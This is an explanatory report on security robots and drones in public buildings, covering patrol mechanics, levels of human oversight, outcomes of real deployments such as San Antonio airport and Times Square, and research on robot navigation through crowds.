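# Security drones and mobile robots in public buildings: reliability, limits of autonomy and human oversight

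## What are security robots and drones, and what do they do inside a building?

A security robot is a mobile ground machine, on wheels or legs, that carries cameras and other sensors through a site to watch, report or respond. Small drones do similar work from the air. Offices, malls, stations, airports, hospitals and schools use these machines mostly for the duller parts of a guard's job: patrolling the same corridors several times a night, checking that doors are shut, and investigating alarms. Most of these buildings already have fixed cameras and door sensors, and the robot adds a moving viewpoint. It can do very little physically about what it finds. It usually has a light, a loudspeaker and perhaps a siren, and a person has to handle anything they can't.

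### The main types of machine

Most indoor patrol robots run on wheels. The Cobalt robot, which the American company Cobalt AI sells to large firms, is typical. Axios' *Robots are your new office security guard* described it in 2023 as five feet tall and moving at three miles an hour, about walking pace. Fabric panels make it look like office furniture, and tapping the tablet on its front connects the user to a person in a call centre. Cobalt adapts each robot to its building's ramps and lifts, and the robot does not go outdoors. Knightscope, which makes the wheeled K5, sells to a wider range of places. Axios listed malls, hotels, warehouses and industrial sites among the places where Knightscope and its competitor SMP Robots had deployed robots.

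Most wheeled robots cannot climb stairs, but Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, can. The security company Asylon mounts a sensor pack on Spot's back and sells the combination as DroneDog. According to Equipment World's *DroneDog Security Robot Patrols Your Jobsites So You Don’t Have To*, the pack includes a thermal camera with 20-times zoom and software that classifies what the cameras pick up. The robot recharges in a weatherproof box between rounds. DroneDog mainly patrols the outdoor perimeters of warehouses, factories and construction sites, so it is better evidence of how a company organises robot patrols than of how a legged robot performs in a hospital corridor.

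Small indoor drones are the newest type. The current example is Ring's Drone Cam, a 165-gram quadcopter for homes that flies for about eight minutes on a charge. Ring plans to release it in January 2027 but still needs authorisation from the US communications regulator before it can do so.

### Ring Rover and the price of patrol hardware

Ring, the Amazon subsidiary best known for video doorbells, announced the Rover Cam, a two-wheeled robot for businesses, on 10 November 2026, the same day as the drone. It costs $999.99, according to CNA's *Amazon's Ring launches flying camera, autonomous security robot*. The robot has a screen, a siren and a camera on a periscope that rises to about four feet, high enough to look over a shop counter. Its direct predecessor, Astro for Business, went on sale in November 2023 at $2,349.99, so the entry price has fallen by 57 per cent in three years.

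Ring had not shipped the Rover by early December 2026. It was taking pre-orders and had set the first deliveries for 16 December, so nearly everything known about the Rover comes from Ring and from press demonstrations.

The sticker price also excludes the subscription required for scheduled patrols. For the earlier robot, Ring's *Astro secure* listed $80 a month for patrols and alerts, or $179 a month with remote guards added. A year at the higher rate cost almost as much as the robot. Buyers also risk the service being shut down. Amazon withdrew Astro for Business less than a year after launch, and the robots stopped working in September 2024. Eastern Eye's *Amazon turns its Astro robot into a business security guard* reported that customers received refunds and a $300 credit towards other security products. The Rover's buyers take a similar risk because the robot depends on cloud processing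 to find its way around.

Amazon estimates that its thousand-dollar Ring Rover Cam can run for about 30 minutes per charge and cover about 5,000 square feet on one floor, slightly more than a basketball court, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils Ring Rover Cam for business patrols*. Recharging takes about 45 minutes, according to Cybernews' *Amazon’s Ring debuts $250 security drone to patrol your home*. If the robot drains its battery and then fully recharges it each time, it can move for 30 minutes out of every 75, or four hours in a ten-hour night. It spends the other six hours on its dock as a fixed camera, still able to detect people moving in front of it. That might be adequate for a small shop, but it would not be for a railway station.

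Larger robots are an alternative to paid guards rather than to cameras. Axios cited an estimate by Forrester, a market-research firm, that a company saves $79,000 a year by using a robot guard instead of a human one. The company saves this money only if the robot replaces a guard's paid hours, but the same article describes guards moving to other tasks, including programming and maintaining the robots.

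### One patrol, step by step

Suppose an office building has closed for the night, a wheeled robot is patrolling the second floor, and a cleaner has propped a fire door open with a bin.

A security robot's work starts with a map, made well before the patrol. According to *Ring Drone Cam e Rover Cam* (2026), the Rover can explore a site by itself and build the map from its sensor data. The software then recognises rooms and suggests patrol points, such as a back door or a long corridor, and the customer can add more. Cobalt's robots also follow routes that someone has defined in advance. In both cases, the map shows the building as it was on the day it was mapped.

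Next the robot needs localisation, an estimate of where it is on that map. A wheeled robot can estimate its position by counting wheel turns, but wheels slip, and the error grows with distance. It keeps correcting the estimate by comparing what its sensors detect (walls, corners, door frames) with what the map shows at that spot. This comparison can go wrong near reflective or transparent surfaces. Dave Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, acknowledged in Fortune (2022) that Astro could still get confused near floor-to-ceiling glass with a mirror close by. He called such rooms rare, which may be true of houses, but glass walls and mirrors are common in malls, airports and office lobbies. Localisation errors affect security as well as steering, because a robot that has lost its place can send a picture of an open door labelled with the wrong location.

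Once the software has a position and a destination, it plans a route. Ring's system calculates the fastest path to the chosen point. For patrols, Hodgens, who works for Asylon, recommends frequent checks on a slightly variable schedule, so that nobody can learn the timetable. If another Ring sensor trips during a round, the Rover interrupts it and drives to the spot without waiting for an instruction.

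A robot may encounter a chair that was not in the corridor when the robot made its map. Its sensors detect the chair, and its planner plans a path around it. If the planner finds no safe path, the robot stops. Forrester's analysts considered it a real weakness of ground robots that a misplaced chair can disrupt them.

When the robot reaches the fire door at 3 a.m., a classifier (software that sorts images into categories) labels the door as open, although it is scheduled to be shut. A thermal camera shows a warm body in the dark, and Astro's microphones could pick up breaking glass or a smoke alarm.

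The robot then sends an alert, typically with an image, a time and a position. Cobalt's alerts go to its call centre. DroneDog's go to Asylon's operations centre, a room, often off site, where staff watch alerts and video from many machines. The Rover's go to the customer through the Ring app.

Someone now has to look at the picture and judge whether it matters. Hodgens writes that the alarms robots respond to are often false, and he presents the robot as a cheap way to check them before anyone sends a guard. The alert about the door is correct, but the picture does not show whether anything is wrong. The cleaner may be coming back in two minutes, or somebody may have used the door to get in. The reviewer might turn the camera to look down the corridor, speak through the robot's loudspeaker, or telephone the guard on duty. If the door needs closing, a person walks over and moves the bin.

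### Moving, recognising and deciding

A patrol involves three tasks that sales material often presents as one. Moving requires a map, localisation, route planning and obstacle avoidance. Recognising means turning sensor data into a statement such as "this door is open" or "there is a person here". Deciding means choosing how to respond.

Security robots and drones normally move autonomously but have no authority to make important decisions. Cobalt AI's *Cobalt® Security Robot* advertises autonomous robots and also promises that security specialists verify events before escalating them. The robot drives itself and software flags what looks unusual, but people judge the result, so a buyer would be wrong to read "autonomous" as covering all three tasks.

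The distinction also affects how to read manufacturers' published figures. Asylon claims more than 250,000 automated missions for DroneDog and its outdoor drones together, and more than 150,000 miles of patrol for DroneDog alone. These figures measure movement, and a robot could cover all those miles without a fall yet report none of the open gates it passed. Judging recognition requires knowing how many gates were open and how many of them the robot reported. It is even harder to measure decisions, because that requires counting how often the response suited the event.

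Errors in the three tasks also come to light in different ways. When a robot gets stuck, it stays there until someone notices and fetches it. When it fails to recognise an open door, it logs an uneventful patrol, just as it would if the door had been shut. Bad decisions often happen because the robot lacks facts that no camera could supply, for instance that the building manager had told the movers they could prop the door open until four.

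### Three modes of human control

People can supervise these tasks more or less closely, and the door at 3 a.m. is a convenient case for each arrangement.

With a **human in the loop**, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it or performs it remotely. For example, the robot sends its picture of the open door and waits. An operator looks at it, asks for a view of the corridor, and sends a guard. If the operator is busy with another site, no guard goes and the door stays open. Amazon sold a service of this kind with Astro for Business. Neowin's *Amazon announces Astro for Business, a robotic security guard for workplaces* described how the robot raised an alert about, for example, an unrecognised person. Remote agents could then open the live video, steer the robot towards the problem (teleoperation) and call the emergency services.

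With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The robot plays a recorded warning at the door and requests a guard on its own. The operator sees the request on a screen and can cancel it. If the operator is busy, the guard comes whether or not one is needed. How well this works depends on whether the operator notices a mistake in time to stop it.

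Under **full autonomy**, nobody approves the robot's actions or watches as they happen. The robot classifies the door as open, sounds its siren, calls the police and files a report that the manager reads the next morning. It would do the same if the person at the door were a paramedic whom a colleague had let in.

These modes apply to actions, and one robot can operate under all three in the same minute. It may steer around the chair unsupervised, begin responding to an alarm while an operator watches, and need approval before anyone calls the police. The phrase "human in the loop" on a brochure therefore means little unless the reader knows which actions must wait for a human. Hodgens uses it for both pre-programmed alarm responses and direct teleoperation, which give the person very different amounts of control.

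Oversight also depends on who receives the alerts. Cobalt and Asylon employ people to answer them at night. A shop owner with a Rover receives them on a phone and is probably asleep at 3 a.m. This arrangement nominally has a human in the loop, but nobody reviews an alert until the owner wakes up.

### When the building is open

Ring described Astro for Business as a robot for patrolling after hours, and the patrol above took place in an empty office. Both reflect the fact that an empty building is the easiest to patrol. The job changes when people who have every right to be there are present, which can also happen at night. A hospital has patients and visitors at 3 a.m., and at Mercedes-Benz Stadium in Atlanta, DroneDog works the night shift in an outdoor area that is open to the public.

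Recognition is the first function to get worse in a busy public building. In a closed office, "report any moving person" is a workable rule because almost anyone it detects is worth checking. In a station at five in the afternoon, the same rule would produce constant alerts. The software would have to pick out a person who is doing something wrong from hundreds who are not, and that depends on intentions and permissions as much as on anything visible.

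Moving around is also harder in a busy building. Staff rearrange chairs, displays and queue barriers, and people leave luggage where the map shows open floor. Crowds block gaps along the robot's planned route. Children are short, change direction suddenly, and may run up to touch the machine. The robot's response also needs rethinking, because a siren that would disturb at most an intruder in an empty warehouse would reach hundreds of people in a full mall who don't know what it means.

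Security robots also raise a question of consent. An employer can tell staff that a robot is coming, and Axios found companies holding naming competitions and loading trivia games onto the screen to make it welcome. Passengers, patients and visiting parents have not agreed to the robot's presence, and may not know whether it will stop for them, whether it is recording, or who is on the other end. Eastern Eye raised this question about the Rover's surveillance of employees, visitors and customers. Ring points to visible recording lights and to a sleep mode that lowers the camera and turns off the microphone. Visitors can see from the lights when the robot is recording, but only its owner can set sleep mode, so customers who don't want to be on video can't use it.

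## How well have security robots performed in real deployments?

The non-profit news outlet Proof News counted at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended, according to *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, an article it published with 404 Media in August 2026. Knightscope had both won and lost the most contracts.

The reporters searched news articles and contacted contract holders, so they found robots involved in public disputes or accidents but probably missed those that have patrolled the same office for years without incident. The sample of 21 programmes is also small compared with the number of robots in use. Daxbot, an Oregon company, alone had 30 to 40 security robots running in early 2026, according to Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage*. So 13 out of 21 is not a failure rate for the industry. Some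 customers did not reply, so some of the other eight programmes may also have stopped.

Contracts also end for reasons that have little to do with how well the robot works. In 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, gave up its Knightscope robot after a widely shared report that the shelter was using it to deter homeless encampments. Morris (2017) reported in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* that the shelter had received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism. New York's police returned a leased Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021, also after a public outcry. Other deployments ended because the pilot reached its end date or the money ran out.

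### Two indoor trials: San Antonio airport and Times Square

San Antonio International Airport gave its robot an unusually narrow job, which makes the result easier to interpret. Staff and contractors often open secured doors by mistake, and federal rules require the airport to respond each time. The robot, a Knightscope K5, would go to the door and connect to the airport's command centre, where an official would check the person's badge and clearance. According to San Antonio Report, the director of airports, Jesus Saenz, stressed in the February 2024 council debate that the robot would work in secured areas and not among the public. The council approved the contract seven to three. It cost $21,000 for the first year and, as KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024) reported, $109,000 if the airport used all five years. The airport could leave the contract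 after 30 days.

The airport tested the robot for a month and did not take up the lease. An airport spokesperson told Proof News that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way, and that it did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, also lists problems with camera focus and the live video and audio feeds. The lease cost $1,750 a month, so price was probably not the obstacle.

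A month is short, and some of the faults may have been early problems that could be fixed. Knightscope planned to service the robot every two weeks, which allows about two visits. The airport's account also doesn't give the number of alarms or the response times, so we can't tell how often the robot failed. Even so, the job was indoors, with no crowds and a clear test of success, and the customer chose not to continue even though it could have done so at low cost.

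*Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport* (SecurityInfoWatch, September 2024) carried the company's announcement of a new deployment at San Antonio's airport. Anyone judging the K5 by Knightscope's press releases would have counted that deployment as a success.

New York's police tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station in autumn 2023. It patrolled a set route along a passageway between midnight and six in the morning and stayed off the platforms. Mayor Eric Adams said the robot cost $9 an hour and called it a good investment, but his figure left out the police. Sommerfeldt, in *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*, reported that two officers had to accompany the robot at all times, which Adams suggested was to keep people from vandalising it. After two months of patrols the robot went into a storage room in the station,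 and it was still there two months later, while the city's six-month contract was still running. The mayor's office would not say how much the city had paid. If it paid the roughly $12,250 that officials had estimated beforehand, and the robot patrolled every night for two months, each hour of patrol cost about $33, excluding the officers' wages.

It is hard to tell how the city benefited from the pilot. According to New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), the inspector general asked the police for information on its outcome and had received none by May 2024. The only record the police supplied was a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the pilot began. The police told the inspector general they had no plans to use the robot again. The pilot therefore provides decent evidence about cost and supervision,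 but almost none about whether the robot could spot trouble.

### Garages and a campus: Dublin, Salem and Tempe

The other three named cases took place in car parks and on an open campus, so they are only partly relevant to indoor work. A garage has walls, ramps and a roof, but also moving cars and fewer pedestrians than a station.

Dublin, Ohio, put a K5 in the Rock Cress Parking Garage on 25 July 2025 and ended the programme on 12 May 2026. The city planned to put a second robot in a downtown park but never deployed it. (404 Media mistakenly places the first robot in that park.) Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reported that in nearly ten months the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. Dublin had paid $128,080 for a year of both robots and expected $60,532 back, which would leave a net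 cost of $67,548, or about $230 for each day the first robot was in service.

The lack of arrests is weaker evidence against the robot than it seems. There would be no arrests if nobody committed a crime in the garage, if the robot scared thieves away, or if it rolled past a break-in without noticing. To distinguish these cases, Dublin would have had to count the thefts that drivers reported from the garage and check how many the robot had on video. Knutsson reports that Dublin collected no other performance metrics because the pilot was intended to test the robot before any expansion. That is an odd reason, since a city most needs performance data before it expands a program. Dublin concluded that the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs", and it has since added gate arms and mirrors to the garage.

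In February 2026, Salem, Oregon, rented Daxbots, three-foot wheeled robots, for the Pringle Parkade, a downtown garage with a history of reckless driving, trespassing and parties. Two robots shared the patrol from 4 p.m. to 7 a.m., with a third as a spare. When a robot detected a person, someone at Daxbot's office in another town watched the video and decided whether to call a guard or the police. The City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026) put the price at $12 an hour, about a third of a contracted guard's. The city had also considered recorded fixed cameras at $187,000. At 15 hours a day, the robots would have cost as much as the cameras after a little under three years, although only the robots' price included people to watch the video.

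The city planned a two-month pilot, but 404 Media describes one that lasted three months and ended in April, when there was no further funding for robots. A police sergeant later said complaints about the garage had been "drastically down" since the pilot ended, but he could not say whether traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols explained the drop. This is poor evidence that the robots worked, because complaints fell after they left and the city had also added traffic-calming devices to the garage.

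The evidence from Tempe, Arizona, is even thinner. Daxbots patrolled IDEA Tempe, an outdoor campus of offices and other businesses, and ordered people to leave. Voice Media Group's *Uncanny Valley* describes two of them telling three men on motorised boards that they were trespassing, while a regular visitor, Adam Pioth, calmed the men down. Pioth later told Proof News that the robots had stopped accusing him of trespassing and would just stop, look at him and drive on slowly. The robots were gone by March 2026. Neither the campus nor Daxbot explained why, so the case supports no conclusion about reliability. It suggests, however, that the spoken warnings, which Daxbot promotes as a way to stop trouble early, did not impress the people who heard them most often.

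### Customers who came back, and one who did not

A repeat order is better evidence than a first order, because the buyer has already seen the robot at work. In the clearest example, Knightscope announced in September 2024 that a casino and entertainment company had just put its robots into a tenth property, under an agreement that allows for 43. Similarly, Axios reported that the delivery company DoorDash was using Cobalt's indoor robots across its corporate sites for patrols, alarm responses and escorts. Cobalt's president said that DoorDash's security director no longer had to deal with guards calling in sick and got faster responses. Daxbot also has robots in Salem's downtown shopping centre, and its *Salem Center Deploys Oregon-Made Dax Robots to Enhance Guest Safety* describes them circulating during opening hours.

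All three accounts come from the seller. They show that some private buyers found the robots worth paying for, which the Proof News count could easily miss. The buyers' reasons are unknown. A casino, for example, may value a highly visible machine at the door even if it never detects anything.

Ademco Security, a systems integrator based in Singapore, tested several companies' ground robots from 2015 to the end of 2016 and then gave up on them. Its strategy director, Patrick Lim, explains why in *This integrator tried security robots. “No, thank you,” he says* (Thomas, 2020). Ademco had no complaint about the navigation software, but some of the robots toppled on uneven ground, people could carry off the smallest one (12 kilograms), and the largest (180 kilograms) got stuck in crowded areas. People also gathered round the robots or blocked them, and a two-hour patrol took two and a half hours.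 Ademco moved to autonomous drones. The robots it tried are now a decade old, so their problems with toppling and getting stuck may not be typical of current models, but better software would not stop people from standing in a robot's way.

### What the suppliers' figures leave out

The mission and mile totals that Equipment World reported for Asylon show that its robots run routinely and that customers keep them busy. But the totals grow with every year and every added robot, even if the robots don't get any better. Asylon's staff can also intervene from its operations centre, and the totals don't show how often they had to.

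Forrester's estimate that each robot saves $79,000 a year should also be read with caution. Guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year on average, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by 404 Media, so the estimate is roughly the pay of two full-time guards. A company can save that much if the robot takes over a post that would otherwise be staffed round the clock, which takes at least four people, but an office with one night guard cannot. In Times Square, the robot added the cost of two officers.

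Knightscope, the leading supplier of robots to replace guard hours, has concluded that it needs to sell guard hours too. In 2026 it bought Event Risk, a national guard company, and it now sells robots, software and guards together. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything. The company has made net losses since it began in 2013, so it had commercial reasons to enter a bigger market, and the purchase is not an admission that the robots failed.

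### The measures a buyer would need

Five figures would tell a buyer much more than miles or missions. The cases above supply only fragments of them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Nearest figure from the cases above |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Hours on patrol, divided by hours the contract promised | New York: two months of patrols in a six-month contract |
| Time or distance between takeovers | Patrol hours or miles, divided by the number of times a person had to steer, restart or fetch the robot | Asylon: miles, without takeovers |
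| False alarms per patrol | Alerts about threats that were not there, divided by patrols | Salem: no calls to guards or police early in the trial, without a count of the alerts that staff dismissed |
| Missed detections | Staged events that the robot did not report, divided by all staged events | None |
| Injuries per hour among people | Injuries, divided by hours of driving with people nearby | Press reports of single accidents, such as a child's injury in 2016, without the hours |

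Suppliers need to report these figures together, because they can improve one at the expense of another. A robot that rarely raises an alert will have few false alarms but many missed detections. Keeping a robot on its dock avoids takeovers but makes its availability very poor.

Records of ordinary patrols don't show missed detections, so the buyer has to stage incidents to test for them. A building manager could prop open 30 doors over several weeks, on nights the supplier doesn't know about, and count the alerts. Even if the robot reports all 30, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. This estimate uses the statistical rule of thumb that, after a run of trials with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about three divided by the number of trials.

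By the same rule, a short pilot can establish little about safety. Six hours a night for two months is about 360 hours. Even if the Times Square robot hurt nobody in that time, the result would be compatible with one injury every 120 hours, or every 20 nights, which no station would accept. Showing that the robot injures no more than one person a year on the same schedule would take about 6,600 hours of driving among people without an injury. One robot would need three years to do this, but a supplier with dozens of robots could publish that many hours within a year.

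### Do security robots reduce crime?

In *It’s All About the Results!* (2026), Knightscope says its robots reduce crime and gives before-and-after figures for six customers. A police department in Los Angeles County went from 48 reports of crime to 26. A San Francisco parking structure went from an average of 20 crimes a month to two in a year, and a hospital network went from two crimes a week in its car parks to none in the first year.

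These are big drops, and random variation is unlikely to explain all of them. If the two Los Angeles periods were equally long, for instance, chance alone would rarely reduce 48 reports to 26. But the company chose which customers to list, and it gives no figures for similar places without robots. Owners tend to buy security after an unusually bad spell, when incidents would probably fall anyway. They also tend to buy several things at once, as Salem and Dublin did, which makes the robot's effect hard to isolate. Thieves may also have moved to nearby garages, which would help the customer but not reduce crime in the city. At least three of the six results concern parking or vehicle break-ins, so they are weak evidence of how a robot would perform inside a hospital or an office.

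Academic research on security robots has mostly studied how people respond to them rather than how well they perform in real deployments. For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?*, Marcu, Lin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people in the United States about their views of security robots, using photographs with a K5 digitally added. The earlier research they review deals largely with whether people trust, accept or obey these robots, but two of its findings are relevant to deterrence. In one experiment, people cheated slightly more, and felt less guilty about it, when a robot was in authority than when a human was. In another, about half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. Cheating in a laboratory is very different from breaking into cars, but the first result is a reason not to assume that a robot deters crime as well as the guard it replaces.

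A convincing study would need many sites and some control over which of them get robots. Suppose a single garage averages two break-ins a month and a robot prevents a quarter of them. Over ten months the expected number falls from 20 to 15, but the count would often vary by four or five without a robot, so a pilot there could not detect the improvement. Now suppose a city has 20 such garages and randomly picks ten to get robots for six months. On average, the garages without robots would have 120 break-ins and the others 90. That gap is about twice the usual random variation, which is just about enough to detect. Real garages differ from one another, so a study would need more sites or more time. A city with fewer robots could rotate them between garages on a random schedule.

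The choice of which crime data to use matters as much. If the figures come from the robots, a good robot will make its garage look more dangerous because it finds incidents that nobody would otherwise have reported. Victim reports and insurance claims avoid this problem if researchers collect them the same way at every site. Researchers should also count crime in the surrounding streets, in case thieves have moved there. Buyers are usually choosing between a robot and other security measures, so a third group of garages should get something cheaper, such as the gate arms and mirrors that Dublin installed.

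## Why do crowds and ordinary buildings defeat autonomous navigation?

Ademco gave up on ground robots partly because people stood in their way. A security robot can usually avoid hitting someone by stopping, but it is much harder for it to keep moving. In a busy corridor, its software may classify every path as unsafe, even though a person would walk through without thinking about it. Roboticists call this freezing. *Unfreezing the Robot*, a 2010 paper by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, described the problem in dense crowds, and researchers still cite it as the original description.

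### How a robot freezes

A conventional navigation system first predicts where each nearby person will go, often by assuming that they will keep the same speed and direction. It then looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. People turn, slow down and stop, so the predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach. A cautious planner therefore keeps the robot out of a region around each person that grows the further ahead it predicts.

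Uncertainty about where people will move can leave a robot in a crowd with almost no free floor to plan through. Suppose people stand at random at a density of ρ people per square metre, and the robot's centre must stay at least R metres from the centre of each person. The share of the floor open to the robot is about e^(−πρR²). With one person per square metre and R at 0.5 metres (half a person's width plus half the robot's), 46 per cent of the floor is open. If uncertainty adds 30 centimetres to R for each second of prediction, 13 per cent is open one second ahead and 2 per cent two seconds ahead, in scattered patches that don't join up. The planner finds no path, and the robot stops. In a lobby with a tenth as many people, 68 per cent of the floor would still be open after two seconds.

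Better prediction would shrink the regions, but that would not always be enough. Four people walking abreast can fill a corridor, leaving no gap even if the robot knew their exact positions two seconds from now. A person coming the other way would keep walking and expect the four to make room. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) attributes freezing to predicting people's motion separately from the robot's own. A system that does this has no model of how people will react to it, so it can't plan on anyone stepping aside.

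### Methods for getting through a crowd

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, assumes that everyone shares the work of avoiding each other. For each neighbour, ORCA calculates which of the robot's possible velocities would lead to a collision within a short time. It then assumes that the robot and the neighbour will each make half of the correction. Every neighbour therefore rules out some velocities, and from those that remain the robot takes the one closest to the velocity it wanted:

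minimise ‖v − v_wanted‖², subject to one linear constraint on v for each neighbour and obstacle.

ORCA needs no training data and works well in moderate traffic. In a dense crowd, though, its constraints may leave no permitted velocity. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) describe in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* how the robot then minimises its risk by standing still, so ORCA can freeze too.

ORCA also depends on other people doing their half of the work of avoiding collisions. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. It ran 500 simulated robot trips through recordings of real pedestrians, with five to 22 people in each scene, in two versions. In one, ORCA also controlled the pedestrians, so they reacted to the robot exactly as an ORCA robot assumes people will. In the other, they followed their recorded paths and ignored the robot. A trip timed out if it took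 more than three times as long as a straight run to the goal.

| Method | Collisions, people react | Timeouts, people react | Collisions, people ignore robot | Timeouts, people ignore robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0% | 23% | 26% | 13% |
| SARL (learned) | 0% | 22% | 71% | 5% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 0% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| Short-range planner alone | 0% | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| HiCrowd (learned guidance plus short-range planner) | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

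The robot hit pedestrians under every navigation method, but only when the pedestrians didn't cooperate. Real people fall somewhere between cooperative and uncooperative. Most will walk round a robot they have noticed, but Zhu and colleagues point out that people may overlook a small one and react too late.

The timeouts deserve as much attention as the collisions. With cooperative pedestrians, the ORCA robot stood still for only 1.3 per cent of the time, yet it timed out on 23 per cent of trips. It was mostly taking detours, with an average path of 40 metres compared with 19 for HiCrowd. A supplier could therefore truthfully claim that its robot almost never freezes, even though it might reach an alarm too late to be useful.

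Joint planning addresses the omission by accounting for how people respond to the robot. Samavi and colleagues' system, SICNav, calculates the robot's path and people's responses together, so a plan can include someone stepping aside. It looks two seconds ahead and replans ten times a second.

This takes a lot of computing, so SICNav models the responses of only the two people the robot would hit soonest. It treats everybody else as a stationary obstacle, which may be adequate in a quiet corridor but ignores the movement of nearly everyone in a station concourse. The method is also sensitive to sensor errors. Samavi and colleagues simulated three people in a corridor 1.75 metres wide and added random errors to the robot's measurements. Once the typical error exceeded 0.03 (about three centimetres, for a position), the differences between SICNav and simpler methods shrank. A plan that relies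 on someone stepping aside can also go wrong if that person is looking at a phone.

The third approach is to let software learn how to move. In reinforcement learning, a program steers a simulated robot through many thousands or millions of steps, gains points for progress, usually loses points for collisions, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to score better. The resulting policy (the rule that turns sensor readings into movements) can handle interactions that nobody knew how to write down. But it is dependable only in conditions like those of its training, and a developer can't easily tell from the policy itself where those conditions end.

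HiCrowd limits this risk by using the learned policy only to pick a point for the robot to follow, preferably behind a group of people going its way, while a conventional short-range planner does the steering. Zhu and colleagues also tested it on a real robot in a science museum on a holiday. In 20 crossings of a wide hall, often with about ten people to get round, they observed no significant problems such as collisions or freezing. But the ethics approval required a person to hold the robot's handle whenever it moved, so the visitors were making room for a person walking with a machine. A security robot would normally be alone, and it would sometimes have to drive towards an alarm while everybody else walked away from the alarm, leaving it no group to follow. Some of the museum crossings did go against the flow, which is encouraging, but 20 trials are too few to establish much.

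### Twenty-one people in nine square metres

Most crowd-navigation research uses sparse crowds. Zhang and colleagues list ten earlier learned methods, eight of which were tested at no more than 0.4 people per square metre. A hospital corridor can reach two people per square metre during a shift change, according to the same paper.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a learned policy for much denser crowds. They simulated an open arena three metres by three, with the robot, its goal and the pedestrians placed at random. They trained the policy with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 people per square metre, running 500 trips at each density. In the densest crowd, the robot reached its goal on more than 99 per cent of trips, and on 86 per cent it did so without touching anyone. It stood still less than 1 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of trips on which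 each method reached the goal without a collision.

| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' policy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| LSTM-RL (learned, similar inputs) | 91% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| ORCA | 95% | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Social force model (simulated repulsion from people) | 43% | 41% | 36% | 29% |
| DS-RNN (learned) | 44% | 36% | 28% | 12% |
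| SARL (learned) | 47% | 34% | 28% | 10% |

ORCA froze more often as the crowd thickened. DS-RNN and SARL also froze more, and they had high collision rates. Zhang and colleagues claim a lead of more than 60 percentage points over existing learned methods. That is true of DS-RNN and SARL, but LSTM-RL, also a learned method, trailed by only 12 points, about the same as ORCA. ORCA also had an advantage in this comparison, because Zhang and colleagues gave it the exact position and speed of every pedestrian, which no real robot has.

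A buyer can learn most from a version of the policy that Zhang and colleagues deliberately weakened. The full version receives the positions of only the nearest pedestrians, up to a fixed number. Without that cap, the policy performed as well as the full version with up to 15 people, and 95 per cent of trips were free of collisions. With 17 people, one more than the training maximum, the figure fell to 25 per cent, and with 21 it was 2 per cent. In training, the inputs reserved for a seventeenth person had always held the same filler value, and the policy failed when real measurements appeared there. A manager who tested such a robot on ordinary days would see an excellent record and get no warning that it could fail in a larger crowd, such as on the first day of the sales.

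The 14 per cent failure rate in this dense crowd was for very short trips. Two random points in a three-metre square are about 1.6 metres apart on average, so a 30-metre corridor with the same crowd all the way along would amount to about 19 such trips. If each carried the same risk, the robot would have a 94 per cent chance of touching somebody before it reached the end. Even if every simulated trip had covered the arena's full diagonal of 4.2 metres, the chance would be 64 per cent. With 11 people in the arena instead of 21, and assuming 1.6-metre trips, the chance would be about one in two.

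These are rough estimates. Simulated pedestrians follow fixed rules, while a real person might turn a shoulder at the last moment to avoid contact, but a real robot's sensors miss people hidden behind others. The simulation also counts a brushed sleeve as a collision, and whether a contact hurts anyone depends on the robot's weight and speed. Still, a security robot might drive that corridor several times a day, and no hospital would accept a contact on most of its trips, so the robot should stay docked at two people per square metre, even with the best policy in this test.

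### Collisions in a nearly empty factory

A different simulation produced collisions even in a sparse crowd. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans a robot's tasks, a separate program checks each route against rules about speed and distance from people, and Nav2, a standard open-source navigation package, drives the robot. The researchers tested the system on a simulated wheeled robot in a factory of roughly 1,200 square metres and varied the number of people walking about from none to 50.

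With ten people in the factory, about one for every 120 square metres, the robot kept roughly a metre away from everyone and had no collisions. Collisions began above about 20 people (0.016 per square metre), and with 50 the robot averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. Nukapotula and colleagues attribute this to Nav2's short-range planner, which could not find a way through the densest clusters in the time allowed. The extra rules did not prevent this because they can reject a bad route, but the robot still needs the planner to find a good one.

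Even 0.016 is not a safe limit, because the robot had one collision in a separate set of five factory missions with only 9 to 15 people present. Once again, a cluster of people had left it with no acceptable route. Nukapotula and colleagues ran each mission only once, so the true collision rate could be much higher or lower than one in five.

Read side by side, the two simulations seem to show that Zhang and colleagues' robot can tolerate more than a hundred times as many people per square metre. They can't support that conclusion, for several reasons:

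- The factory density is an average over the whole floor, most of which was empty. People meet in aisles, and the density around the robot at the moment of a collision may have been far higher than 0.016. In a nine-square-metre arena, the average and the local density are nearly the same.
- A factory mission was about 64 metres long on average, with shelves and aisles to get round, while an arena trip was a metre or two across open floor. A longer run has more chances to go wrong.
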